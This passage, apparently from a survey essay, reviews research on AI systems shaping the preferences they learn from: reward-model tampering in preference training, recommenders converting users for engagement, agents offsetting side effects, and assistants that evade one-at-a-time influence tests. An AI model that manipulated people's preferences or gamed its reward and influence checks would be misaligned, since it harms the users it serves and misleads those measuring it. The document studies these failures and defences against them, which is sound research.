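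A system that avoids learning from its own influence can still learn from the influence of other systems. One commenter on *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* imagined several groups that each build a market predictor and sometimes erase its output. When one group erases its prediction, traders can still read the other groups' predictions, so its predictor learns from a market that the others have moved.

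Uninfluenceable learning also doesn't stop a system from changing the person. In the lock-in case from Carroll and colleagues, the system used a fixed record of what Bob wanted and still had an incentive to convert him again.

A commenter on *uninfluenceable agents* describes a deeper objection, which they attribute to a pessimist about value learning. The definition requires a fact about what people want that exists before the agent acts. The pessimist thinks people construct their deepest values over time by reflecting, so no such fact exists at the start. Another commenter replied that the values are already implicit in how a person's brain works. Much of the disagreement seems to depend on which values are at issue. Ana probably already has a view about how much politics she wants to read tomorrow, but she may have no settled view about how society should look in a century. The view she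 eventually forms could depend heavily on which people or AI systems she discusses it with.

### Preference training in practice

*REALab* (2020), which introduced the simulated world used to test decoupled approval, argues that a system's actions can influence any kind of feedback it receives. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is an obvious candidate for this influence, because the answers people compare usually come from the chatbot being trained. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) tested how much this matters.

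Researchers trained a small language model so that, when a prompt contained the phrase "can you", it gave either good answers that tended to mention "AI" or poor answers that did not. GPT-4.1, standing in for human raters, then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers paired the best answer with the worst. In 41.21% of the pairs, only the preferred answer mentioned "AI", and in 0.12% only the rejected one did. When people did the ranking, the figures were 36.05% and 1.31%.

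The raters chose answers for their quality. When two answers were similar, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the keyword 79.4% of the time. But a comparison records only which answer won, and the reward model trained on these comparisons scored the answer with the keyword higher in 76.9% of similar pairs. After further training against that reward model, the share of the chatbot's answers that mentioned "AI" rose from 19.4% to 100%. When the researchers built a model whose good and bad answers were equally likely to contain the keyword, the comparisons no longer favoured the keyword, and selecting the highest-scoring answers did not make it more common.

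This shows that the learning process is riggable in the formal sense, because a chatbot that behaves differently produces a different reward function even when the standards for judging answers stay the same. It is weaker evidence about what commercial chatbots do. The researchers built in the link between quality and the keyword, and they say it is unknown whether such links arise in standard training. Their model also had no plan to shape its own reward. The raters' preferences never changed, so the chatbot influenced only the evidence about those preferences.

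Two further experiments show that an uninfluenceable reward function guarantees little. Hahm and colleagues used four reward models that other groups had built. These models preferred answers without the keyword, and the chatbot could not affect them. Yet picking the highest-scoring of several answers made the keyword more common, because the chatbot's better answers contained it.

They also used the skewed comparisons to train two other models that had no link between quality and the keyword. These models had produced none of the answers in the comparisons, so they had no control over the data. Mentions of "AI" still rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one model and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other.

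## The system switched off as a baseline

A counterfactual agent needs a default policy, and the simplest is to do nothing. Ana's judgement would then count as uninfluenced if she would have reached it with the system switched off. Carroll and colleagues developed this idea in a model of people whose preferences can change, including through an AI system's influence.

### A reward function that moves

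The usual model of a system acting over time has a set of situations, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the situation, and one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues add a variable, θ, for the person's state of mind, and give each state of mind its own reward function, R_θ. A single rule then moves the situation and the person together:

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This is the probability that action a turns situation s and state of mind θ into s′ and θ′. For example, showing Bob a video changes what is on his screen and may also change what he thinks of such videos.

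The variable θ covers anything that affects how someone would score an outcome at a given moment, including beliefs and moods. Carroll and colleagues define it broadly because methods that learn from clicks and ratings can't separate these things from lasting preferences. Someone who has just eaten breakfast will rate a suggestion of breakfast low, and a learner could record that as a new reward function.

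Let ξ stand for a path of states of mind over time, and π_noop for the do-nothing policy ("noop" is short for "no operation"). Natural drift is the set of probabilities P(ξ | π_noop), one for each path the person might take. In this notation, a policy π influences the person if

P(ξ | π) ≠ P(ξ | π_noop)

The comparison is between probabilities with the system on and off, so whether somebody changes her mind does not settle whether the system influenced her. Say an election is coming, and Ana has a 30% chance of wanting more politics next year if the feed does nothing and a 50% chance if it runs. The feed influences her even if her view stays the same. If every way her views could develop is equally likely with and without the feed, it has no influence on her, even if she ends the year with completely different views.

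### Bob's case, step by step

In the earlier case of Bob and the conspiracy theories, his score for each action depends on his state of mind when the system takes it.

| Bob's state of mind | System does nothing | System shows a conspiracy theory |
|---|---|---|
| Original | +10 | −100 |
| Converted | −100 | +100 |

Bob converts after seeing one conspiracy theory and returns to his original view after one step in which the system does nothing. Suppose the system adds up his scores as he gives them.

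| Number of steps | Total for doing nothing throughout | Total for showing a conspiracy theory every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 4 | 40 | 200 |

Over three or more steps, converting Bob earns more than leaving him alone. Under the do-nothing policy, he always keeps his original view, so a system that converts him departs from natural drift.

If Bob really hated the idea of becoming a conspiracy theorist, he would arguably have given the first video a far lower score. With a score of −1,000, conversion would still become the best policy, but not until 13 steps, when it would total 200 against 130 for doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues compare adjusting the scores like this to strategic voting. The original Bob could keep lowering his score until conversion was never the best policy, but the converted Bob could respond by raising his own. They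 also note that adding the scores together assumes that a point means the same to Bob before and after his conversion, which many philosophers and economists dispute.

Over three steps, the original Bob would score constant conspiracy theories at −300 and doing nothing at +30, while the converted Bob would score the conspiracy theories at +300 and doing nothing at −300. No policy is best by both reward functions, so a designer has to choose one of the functions. The designer could use natural drift, which selects the original Bob's function because he is the Bob who would exist if the system did nothing.

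### Two objectives built on natural drift

One way to use natural drift is to let the person who would have existed without the system do the scoring. At each step t, the system considers every state of mind the person might have been in by then under the do-nothing policy, and weights each one's score by its probability:

Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | π_noop) · R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

This protects Bob because the original Bob scores every step. The system loses 100 points for each conspiracy theory it shows, so it has no reason to show any. The standard can also change as the person does, unlike one based on her preferences on the first day. If Ana would have become a school governor without the feed, the standard counts her new interest in budgets.

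But the objective only specifies who does the scoring, so the system can still change the actual person for the worse. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man called Derek whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. Left alone, he never tries, so he keeps the ambition. An AI assistant that scores its actions by that ambition will push him into writing poetry. He becomes a poet and hates it, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because it still scores its actions by the ambition he would have had if left alone.

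Clickbait causes a similar failure. Suppose that readers who get ordinary news keep trusting their feed, and that trusting readers click eagerly on clickbait. A system that scores by natural drift will serve clickbait at every step. Its real readers soon become disillusioned, but their disappointment is never counted, because the system uses the scores of the trusting readers they would have been if they had been shown ordinary news. Scoring by natural drift does worse here than the crude method that converted Bob, which would mostly serve news if it looked far enough ahead.

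A stricter objective adds up people's scores as they give them but rules out any policy that departs from natural drift:

maximise Σₜ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), subject to P(ξ | π) = P(ξ | π_noop)

Here θₜ is the person's real state of mind at step t. This protects Bob, Derek and the readers, but it is very restrictive. In the five examples Carroll and colleagues worked through, the best policy under this rule was always the default policy. The rule makes no exception for influence that is small or welcome. An assistant could set Ana's alarm if doing so didn't change her preferences. But if she asked how the council spends its money, it could not give a truthful answer that would make her slightly more likely to care about road repairs. A tutor or a therapy chatbot could hardly operate, because people use them in order to change.

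In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) make a similar complaint about another proposal from Carroll and colleagues. Under that proposal, every version of the person must find the system at least as good as inaction. Inaction always passes this test, so Kanwal and Tran expect the proposal to lead to inaction in many real situations. They consider influence on preferences natural and unavoidable, and want designers to govern how it happens instead of trying to prevent it.

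### Three baselines from research on side effects

Researchers had already run into trouble with do-nothing baselines while working on side effects, such as a robot breaking a vase because nobody told it not to. A common remedy is to subtract a penalty from the robot's reward:

reward for the task − β × (distance between the world as it is and a baseline world)

The number β sets how much side effects matter. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues tested three choices of baseline world in small simulated grids.

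The simplest baseline is the world as it was when the agent started. In one test, the agent had to cross a restaurant where a conveyor belt was carrying a dish of sushi towards a customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state. Under two of the three measures of distance that Krakovna and colleagues tried, the agent took the dish off the belt, although this didn't help with its task. A system that tried to keep Ana's preferences as they were on its first day would have a similar reason to interfere if a friend was about to change her mind.

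The second choice is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing from the start. Natural drift works the same way. In another test, the agent earned a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. The vase breaks in the do-nothing world, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent lifted the vase off, collected its reward and put the vase back on the belt. Researchers call this offsetting. If a tutor earned a reward for teaching Ana about budgets and was then penalized for as long as she stayed interested in them, it would have a reason to make her lose interest. Naiff and Goel (2023) warn in *Low-impact agency* that undoing old changes can be especially harmful, because people may have made decisions based on them. For example, Ana might by then have become a school governor because of her interest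 in budgets.

The third choice resets the baseline at every step, comparing the world with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. This gave the agent no reason to take the sushi or put the vase back. However, it can miss delayed effects. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase will break a moment later whether or not the agent does anything more, so the breakage becomes part of the baseline. The usual fix is to simulate what would follow from acting and from not acting, and to penalize the agent in advance for the difference.

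Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, found a gap in that fix. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase indoors unless the agent closes the door. The agent is penalised for the broken vase when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty, so it has no incentive to do so. The 2018 paper had favoured resetting the baseline at each step, but Krakovna and colleagues now recommended comparing with inaction from the start. A feed could exploit the same gap by persuading Ana to follow an angry commentator. She would then keep reading the commentator every day even if the feed did nothing, so the later changes in her views would count as part of the baseline.

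Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, consider both baselines unsatisfactory, whether the comparison is with inaction from the start or with inaction from each new step. The agent should close the door, which it opened only as a means to an end, but it should not put the vase back on the belt, because saving the vase was the point of the task. The first baseline encourages the agent to undo both actions, and the second encourages it to undo neither.

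Doing nothing can also be dangerous. If an agent driving a car on a winding road stops steering, the car crashes. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if the baseline is reset at each step, the agent would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. A companion chatbot could raise a similar problem. If its sudden silence would distress someone who relies on it every evening, a distressing conversation might look harmless by comparison.

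### What "off" could mean

Doing nothing is easy to define in a grid, where the agent can stay where it is. It is less clear what doing nothing means for a feed. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treated serving the most upvoted news as the default, which they admit was somewhat arbitrary. Researchers who study how ranking amplifies some posts over others most often use a newest-first feed as their baseline, though some have used another recommender, a random feed or no platform at all. The same feed's influence can be large or small depending on which baseline is used.

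Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, define "off" more cleanly to mean that nobody ever managed to turn the AI on. They imagine sending the start signal along a wire through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it, and their baseline is the world in which it does. Lindner and colleagues note that this differs from a baseline in which the AI is running but takes no action, because the AI's mere presence can affect what people do.

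Even this version of "off" might not last. Armstrong and Levinstein concede that if the signal failed, the AI's owners would probably try again. Ana could also open another feed if hers went blank. The do-nothing baseline therefore depends on what the other systems are doing, and "off" could mean at least three things.

Switching the system off could mean turning off this one system while its rivals keep running. This is the easiest version to test, because a company can withhold its own product from some people and see what they do. Ana's figure of 11 in the opening table uses this version. Her feed stops, but her chatbot keeps running, and so do the feeds that her friends and her newspaper's editors use.

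It could also mean that every AI system is switched off today. That removes the rival systems but leaves Ana with ten years of past influence. People have also arranged their work and habits around these systems, so what they said they wanted in the following weeks would partly be a reaction to losing them.

Finally, it could mean that nobody ever built any of these systems. This would remove past influence too, but it requires a different history of the world since at least the 1990s. We supposed that Ana would want 8 political items if she had never used the feed, but everyone around her would still have used theirs. Without any feeds or search engines, she might have had different friends and a different job, and might never have become a school governor.

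Small differences between histories can also grow unpredictably. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that serves apricots instead of biscuits to a capricious voter, who then changes their vote and tips a very close election. They don't think this should count as a high impact, because nobody could have foreseen it, and they suggest counting only predictable effects. This works well enough for a single action like this one. To apply it to the whole history of search engines and feeds, someone would have to say which of their effects were predictable without having seen a world that lacked those systems.

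### Three assistants with the same slant

If each system is tested separately, by switching it off while the others run, every system can pass even though together they shift opinion. This method might still seem reasonable because a company can test only its own product.

Suppose a town is about to vote on a bypass, and each resident asks an AI assistant about it once. Assistants A, B and C each serve a third of the town. Support for the bypass is 60% among residents who hear a slanted answer and 50% among those who hear an even-handed answer or none. If one assistant is switched off, its users split equally between the other two.

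| Which assistants have the slant | All three on | Only A off | Only C off | All three off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 60% | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| A and B, while C is even-handed | 56.7% | 55% | 60% | 50% |

When all three assistants share the slant, together they raise support by 10 points, but switching off any one of them changes nothing because its users get the same answer elsewhere. Each company could run a perfect experiment and truthfully report that its assistant had no effect on the vote. Each assistant would also satisfy the strict rule against departing from natural drift while giving slanted answers to a third of the town.

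The result is stranger when C is even-handed. Switching off A, which is slanted, changes support by 1.7 points, while switching off C changes it by 3.3 points because C's users move to slanted assistants. By this test, the even-handed assistant has twice as much influence as either slanted one, and its maker could reduce its measured influence to zero by copying their slant.

The results are exactly zero only if everyone who loses an assistant switches to another one. If all three assistants were slanted and one in five of A's users didn't use another assistant while A was off, support would fall by about 0.7 points, still far less than 10. Testing assistants one at a time is also a poor way to find out whether real ones share a slant, which is a separate question.

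Armstrong and Levinstein discuss the opposite arrangement. An asteroid is heading for Earth, and two AIs each supply one of the two coordinates needed to aim a laser at it. Each AI considers only the case in which the other is off. The laser then misses and little changes, so both AIs count as having a low impact. In fact both are on, and together they deflect the asteroid. Armstrong and Levinstein intend this as a way to get useful work out of cautious AIs, but harmful influence could have the same structure. One assistant might weaken Ana's trust in her newspaper while another offers her a replacement, though neither would have much effect alone.

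Testing each assistant with its rivals off would detect the slant in the town example, since any slanted assistant running alone raises support from 50% to 60%. It would miss the AIs' influence in the laser example, because neither AI can hit the asteroid alone. Testing each system with the others on would give the opposite results. To be sure of detecting both kinds of joint influence, someone would have to switch systems off in groups. Ten systems can form 1,023 different groups, and no company can switch off its competitors' systems.

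Armstrong and Levinstein recognise that a series of AIs could have a large impact even if no single one did. They suggest making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist and what they produce. However, they call this a patch for one known problem and don't prove that it is the only problem.

### The case for keeping the do-nothing policy

Carroll and colleagues accept that it is hard to say what doing nothing would mean in practice. They defend the do-nothing policy as a tool for analysis that lets them define influence exactly and prove when a scoring rule will encourage it. They add that if nobody can say what inaction would look like for a particular system, designers should be more cautious about how that system might influence people.

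Krakovna and colleagues are similarly modest about their baseline, which they say represents what happens by default and need not be safe or good. It is meant to separate what the agent caused from what would have happened anyway. That distinction concerns responsibility, whereas a value learner has to decide whose judgement to trust. Ana's figure of 11 may be evidence that the feed is responsible for one of the 12 items she asks for, but we would need a further argument to conclude that she should get 11.

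Carroll and colleagues show why by pairing Bob's case with Diana's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. Once she has exercised and feels energetic, she scores a nudge at +100 and being left alone at −100. These scores are the same as Bob's, so natural drift favours the tired Diana as strongly as it favours the original Bob. Many people would side with Bob's original preferences but hesitate over Diana's, yet the two cases are mathematically identical.

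## Simulating how preferences would have drifted

Nobody can observe Ana's natural drift, because she did use the feed. A designer who wants to defer to what she would have wanted without it has to estimate those preferences. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose doing this by simulation. They train a model of how preferences change on a recommender's records, then use it to simulate users under a different recommender.

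The method needs a preference-drift model, a rule for how what people see now affects what they want later. Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024) review existing models in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*. In their simple example, a viewer's attention span halves at each step and then rises by the quality of the video she has just seen. Her watch time is her attention span multiplied by the video's quality. Researchers have usually written such rules by hand, and the rules conflict. Under some, preferences move towards whatever the feed shows, under others they move away from it, and under others still viewers get bored. Carroll and colleagues try to learn the rule from data instead.

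### From logs to simulated users

The data are logs of which items each user saw and which one they chose. The model represents a user's preferences at step t as a list of numbers, uₜ, and each item as a list of the same length, x. Multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results gives the user's engagement with the item, written uₜ·x, which is high when the item suits her. The designer also has to supply a rule for how people choose. Carroll and colleagues use a version of the Boltzmann formula from the first section:

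P(x | selection, uₜ) ∝ (share of the selection made up of x) · exp(β · uₜ·x)

A neural network estimates a user's preferences at the next step from her history. The choice rule turns that estimate into a prediction of what she will pick from the next selection. Because the training data contains no direct record of preferences, training adjusts the network until these predictions fit what users picked.

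To test a new recommender, the program takes a selection of items from it, draws a simulated choice from the model, adds both to the history and repeats. Averaging over many runs gives an estimate of how preferences would develop.

A simulation that starts from Ana's latest click predicts how she would change from now on, after ten years of the feed. Carroll and colleagues therefore describe a second version that tries to "turn back time", in which another network uses a user's later choices to estimate what she wanted when she joined, and the simulation starts from there. A value learner estimating Ana's uninfluenced preferences needs this second version, though it was somewhat less accurate in their tests. The estimate also goes back only as far as the log, so it would still include any influence a search engine had on her before 2016.

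### A random feed in place of no feed

Carroll and colleagues would ideally have compared the recommender's users with people who could see and take in everything available, rather than a small, biased selection, and who had full control over how their own preferences developed. No such people exist, so Carroll and colleagues settled for a feed that picks items at random, which they describe as an approximation to having no recommender. A random feed can't steer anyone towards a goal or deliberately give a false impression of what else is available.

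A random feed can still influence people, because its effect depends on what is in the pool. Suppose Ana wanted 4 political items out of 20 before she joined, and each year her preference moves a quarter of the way towards what her feed shows. The table gives the number of political items she would want after ten years of a random feed.

| Political items per 20 in the pool | Items Ana would want after ten years |
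|---|---|
| 3 | 3.1 |
| 8 | 7.8 |
| 14 | 13.4 |

The middle row gives roughly the 8 in the opening table. But if the pool were mostly political, the "natural" Ana would want more politics than the real Ana does, even though the platform's pool has nothing to do with what she would want without the feed. The pool also depends on the ranked feed, because creators have a reason to make what the ranking favours.

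### What happened to the simulated users

Researchers can't check estimates of real people's preferences against the truth, so Carroll and colleagues simulated users whose preferences they knew. They represented each user's preferences as a direction on a circle and spread the content evenly around it. An item scored 1 if it pointed the same way as the user's preferences and −1 if it pointed the opposite way. The users' preferences changed according to a rule adapted from economics, in which people tend to adopt preferences they expect will be easier to satisfy.

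The logs held 10,000 histories of ten steps each, of which 7,500 went into training. The users in the main test started with preferences around 130°. Carroll and colleagues designed the users to choose more predictably near 80°, and even more so near 270°, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving people to 270°. Under the random feed, most users drifted towards 80°. A recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement drove them to 270°, almost directly opposite 80°.

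They also trained penalised recommenders, which were rewarded equally for how well the chosen items suited the user's current preferences, her initial preferences and the preferences she would have had under the random feed. The table shows each recommender's total score on all three measures. "Short-sighted" recommenders looked only one step ahead.

| Preferences used for scoring | Short-sighted | Long-horizon | Short-sighted, penalised | Long-horizon, penalised |
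|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

The unpenalised long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but its users came to choose things that they would, on balance, have disliked if they had used a random feed instead. The penalty corrected this but reduced engagement by about 30%. Some improvement was to be expected, because the penalised recommenders were trained on the same standards that the table reports.

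These scores use the simulated users' true preferences, which a real company would not have. When Carroll and colleagues trained the penalised long-horizon recommender on the learned model instead, it did almost as well, scoring 5.48, 5.61 and 4.43. The learned model was less reliable for measuring harm. For the unpenalised recommender in the table, it estimated the random-feed score at 2.05, when the true score was −1.09. It still ranked the penalised recommender higher, so a company could have used it to choose the better of the two, but might also have concluded that the worse one was acceptable.

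The training data made the task easier than it would be in practice, because in about 40% of the steps users saw exactly what the random feed would have shown them. Carroll and colleagues also acknowledge that real people's preferences probably change in more complicated ways, partly through beliefs about the world, and that learning this could take much more data.

### Leaving preferences out of the reward

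Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, use a default in a different way. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. A person's political beliefs are an example. Their agent earns credit only for effects that reach its reward without passing through the delicate part. If U is the agent's total reward and Z is the person's preferences, the agent chooses the action a that maximises

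E[U(a, Z under the default)]

A path-specific objective calculates the result of the agent's action using the preferences the person would have had if the agent had taken a default action. Everything else in the calculation responds to the agent's action, so the agent gains nothing by changing the person's preferences. The default preferences are used wherever preferences affect the result, including through the person's behaviour. Changing only who does the scoring still left the assistant in Carroll and colleagues' example with a reason to turn Derek into an unhappy poet.

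Farquhar and colleagues give three ways to choose the default.

| Default | How it fills in the preferences | When it is suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | Simulates how they would change under a trusted policy | The designer can simulate the whole system |
| State baseline | Applies a rule for how they usually change | The designer knows how they tend to change |
| Fixed state | Keeps them as they were at the start | The designer recorded them and expects little change |

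They consider the policy baseline the most principled and the other two rough substitutes. Some evidence suggests that certain preferences are stable. *PRISM-X* (2026) showed people what they had written in 2023 about how they wanted AI to behave, and 92.0% agreed that it still reflected their preferences in 2025. Over the same period, the share who used chatbots daily rose from 5.3% to 32.3%. But seeing their old answer first may have encouraged people to agree with it, and preferences about chatbots may be more stable than interest in political news.

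Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person stands on the short path, beside a river.

| Action | If the person is on the path | If the person is in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | Reward of 1 | Reward of 1 |
| Take the short path | Nothing happens | Reward of 10 |
| Barge | Person falls in the river, reward of 0 | Nothing happens |

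An ordinary agent barges the person into the river and takes the short path, for a total reward of 10. With a fixed-state default, the agent calculates its reward as if the person will stay on the path whatever it does. Barging then gains nothing, so the agent takes the long path and gets 1. A designer could instead penalize barging, but the method is meant for cases where nobody can write down the right penalty.

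If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path and collects 10. Farquhar and colleagues see this flexibility as an advantage. Like uninfluenceable learning, though, the method does not correct for earlier influence, so a new feed with a fixed-state default would keep showing Ana her 12 political items.

### Influence without an incentive

A commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021) gives an example closer to a feed. A site offers a reader up to five links in a row, and she leaves the first time she doesn't click. She clicks on a cat post half the time. She clicks on a first panda post only 40% of the time, but reading it makes her so fond of pandas that she clicks on every later one. Five cat posts get an average of 0.97 clicks, and five panda posts get 2. An agent that leaves her change of opinion out of its calculation values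 the panda posts at only 0.66 clicks, so it shows her cats.

The same commenter points out that the agent can still influence her by accident. If every available post changes people's opinions, the agent will change them whichever post it chooses.

Farquhar and colleagues found accidental influence in their experiment, which used an existing simulation of a recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who clicked became more active, and all users became more interested in whatever they saw. All three defaults slowed the drift in preferences without meaningfully reducing the recommender's accuracy, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the others. But preferences drifted even when the recommender picked articles at random. An accurate recommender caused faster drift because it kept showing users the same topics.

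That random recommender was also the trusted policy in the policy baseline, so the default itself shifted people's preferences. Farquhar and colleagues say their method is safe only if the delicate part of the world is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people already face influences from many directions. Such stability seems less likely if most of those influences come from a few similar chatbots.

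Armstrong and Gorman describe a subtler problem. Leaving preferences out of the calculation works poorly if something closely tied to them stays in. Suppose a mobile game chooses a new player's first opponent and makes money when the player buys equipment. Losing to someone with a flashy, expensive sword makes the player overrate it. The designers could have the system predict purchases as if the player's ranking of the swords had not changed. But the match also changes what the player knows about the game. If that knowledge tends to change along with the ranking, the system can learn to pick the same opponents a manipulative system would.

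### What the data can't separate

Even a company willing to experiment on its users could not measure most path-specific effects. Suppose the feed shows Ana an angry commentator on Monday, and she follows him. On Tuesday, she has more of his posts to click on, an effect the objective should count. Following him also makes her want more politics, an effect the objective should leave out. To separate the two, the designer needs to know how often Ana would click if she followed the commentator but had the preferences she would have had without following him. An experiment can compare people who follow him with people who don't, but it can't produce someone who follows him and has the preferences of someone who never did.

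Farquhar and colleagues accept that experiments can't identify effects lasting more than one step without further assumptions. A simulation can supply those assumptions, because its designer decides how each part responds to the others. The accuracy of the result depends on whether real people behave as the designer assumed.

Logs also make it hard to separate the feed's effect on Ana's interests from the effect of her interests on the feed, which shows her politics partly because it predicts that she will click. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (Merkov, Rohde and colleagues, 2025) shows that common engineering practices, such as building a recommender from separate modules, can hide the information needed to separate these effects, even when the company has recorded everything. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*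 (2026) offers a partial remedy. If a company records an item that its feed might have shown instead, and how likely the feed was to show each of the two, it can estimate the effect of showing one rather than the other, but this is still far from estimating the effect of ten years without the feed.

The choice rule may also be wrong. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), researchers told half the participants in a music study that they would get personalised recommendations at the end. That half behaved differently from the rest, presumably to improve what they would be offered. If Ana skips a story she would enjoy because she doesn't want ten more like it, the model will count the skip as dislike. Carroll and colleagues note that different preferences can also produce identical choices, in which case more data won't help distinguish them.

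### Random feeds for real people

Researchers have fitted drift models to real records. *Causal Disentangled Recommendation Against User Preference Shifts* (2023) fitted one to book ratings, and its estimates tracked changes in what readers chose, but this doesn't show how much of the change the recommender caused. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) used a fitted model to simulate moving everyone to a newest-first feed, and found an average fall of 1.5 reposts per user. The simulation assumed that users would view as many posts as before and keep the same habits, so it could not show whether the new feed would change either.

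Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, tested a nearly random feed on real people. From February to December 2023, an Indian platform similar to TikTok replaced the personalised feeds of about 2 million users, while about 6 million others kept theirs. In the first month, the users who lost personalisation spent 35% less time on the platform and saw 27% fewer toxic posts. Kalra used this category mainly to study attacks on India's Muslim minority. These users shared only 20% fewer toxic posts, because they became more likely to share each one they saw. A later survey of more than 8,000 users found no difference in political attitudes between the groups, and was precise enough to rule out a gap of 5 percentage points.

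Kalra concludes that people's existing tastes drive most of their behaviour and that the feed has limited influence on them. If so, Ana's natural drift might leave her close to where she is now. But everyone in the experiment had already used the personalised feed, and the platform left out anyone who joined after the experiment began, so the survey could have missed any lasting change the feed had already made. Those who had seen the most toxic posts also reported spending more time on other apps, so the random feed partly moved them to another app's recommender.

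The feed was not fully random either. The platform gave each person a random taste profile, but drew the profiles from around the average of users who kept their personalised feeds. People therefore saw roughly what the platform would have shown an average user, whose tastes it had learned from people it was already influencing.

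## Snapshots from before deployment

The methods described so far start with people whom AI has already influenced and try to work out what they would otherwise think. A snapshot avoids this step because it is a record of human judgement from before some AI system arrived. A value learner can treat that record as what people want.

Suppose Ana filled in a reader survey for her newspaper in 2015, the year before she joined the feed, and asked for 4 political items out of 20. The feed had no direct effect on her answer, and a new value learner can't change an answer she has already given. Using that answer as the baseline doesn't require a model of how preferences drift.

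But a snapshot also discards the effects of everything else that has happened to Ana since it was taken. She now asks for 12 items, up from 4 in 2015. We supposed earlier that she would want 8 today if she had never used the feed, so the feed accounts for only half of the increase. The other half came from the rest of her life, perhaps including her work as a school governor. A learner that goes back to 4 items undoes those changes along with the feed's influence.

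A developer can take a snapshot by fitting a preference model (a reward function estimated from people's choices) and then freezing it. Researchers can also use surveys and writing from before a chosen date, or train a language model only on text from before that date and ask it new questions.

### Choosing a date

No available date is free of influence. Each one removes some systems and keeps the effects of older ones.

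| Date of the record | What it predates | Whose influence it still contains |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | ChatGPT | Ranked feeds and web search |
| 2015 | Instagram's ranked feed | Facebook's News Feed and web search |
| 2005 | Facebook's News Feed | Web search |
| 1997 | Google | Earlier search engines, television and newspapers |

Even Ana's 2015 answer came from someone who had used a search engine for years and whose friends read Facebook. An earlier record would contain less of this influence, but it would also be less relevant to her life now, and the youngest adults would have no such record. Waiting doesn't help, because a snapshot taken today would contain every layer in the table, and some of the answers might come from chatbots that respondents used without saying so.

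Researchers could instead ask people what they used to think, but memory is less reliable than a record made at the time. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) discusses a well-known example, the illusion of moral decline. People consistently say that others used to be kinder and more honest, yet in surveys over the years, people's ratings of the morality of those around them have stayed fairly stable. If a value learner asked Ana in 2026 what she wanted in 2015, her answer would reflect how she now remembers 2015, which the feed may have helped to shape.

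### Language models trained only on old text

An old survey covers only the questions that were on it. A language model can produce an answer to almost any question, so one trained only on old text might seem to be a snapshot that can answer new questions. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) calls these "vintage" models and credits the term to the researcher Owain Evans. Telling a modern chatbot to pretend that it is 1930 doesn't reliably keep later knowledge out of its answers.

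The table lists the best-known examples. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a token is a word or part of a word.

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Period or cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.2 billion | 136,302 documents, mostly British | 1800 to 1875 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens | 1700 to 1913 |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | Several cutoffs, 1913 to 1946 |
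| Talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | Before 1931 |
| ChronoGPT | Similar to a version of GPT-2, from 2019 | 7 billion tokens for the first model, 65 billion more for the later ones | One model a year, 1999 to 2024 |

In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe how they built TypewriterLM. Almost 98% of its training text came from digitised books in Harvard's library. They removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' notes, and built the model's vocabulary from the old text. After training on this material, the model could continue a passage but not hold a conversation.

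Luo and colleagues taught their model to converse using example answers built from historical documents. The usual examples, written by people or other chatbots, would have brought in modern attitudes. Apart from a short list of function words such as "the", each answer could contain only words from its source passage. However, a modern chatbot, Claude, wrote the first thousand questions for these answers, and people then checked the questions for knowledge from after the documents were written.

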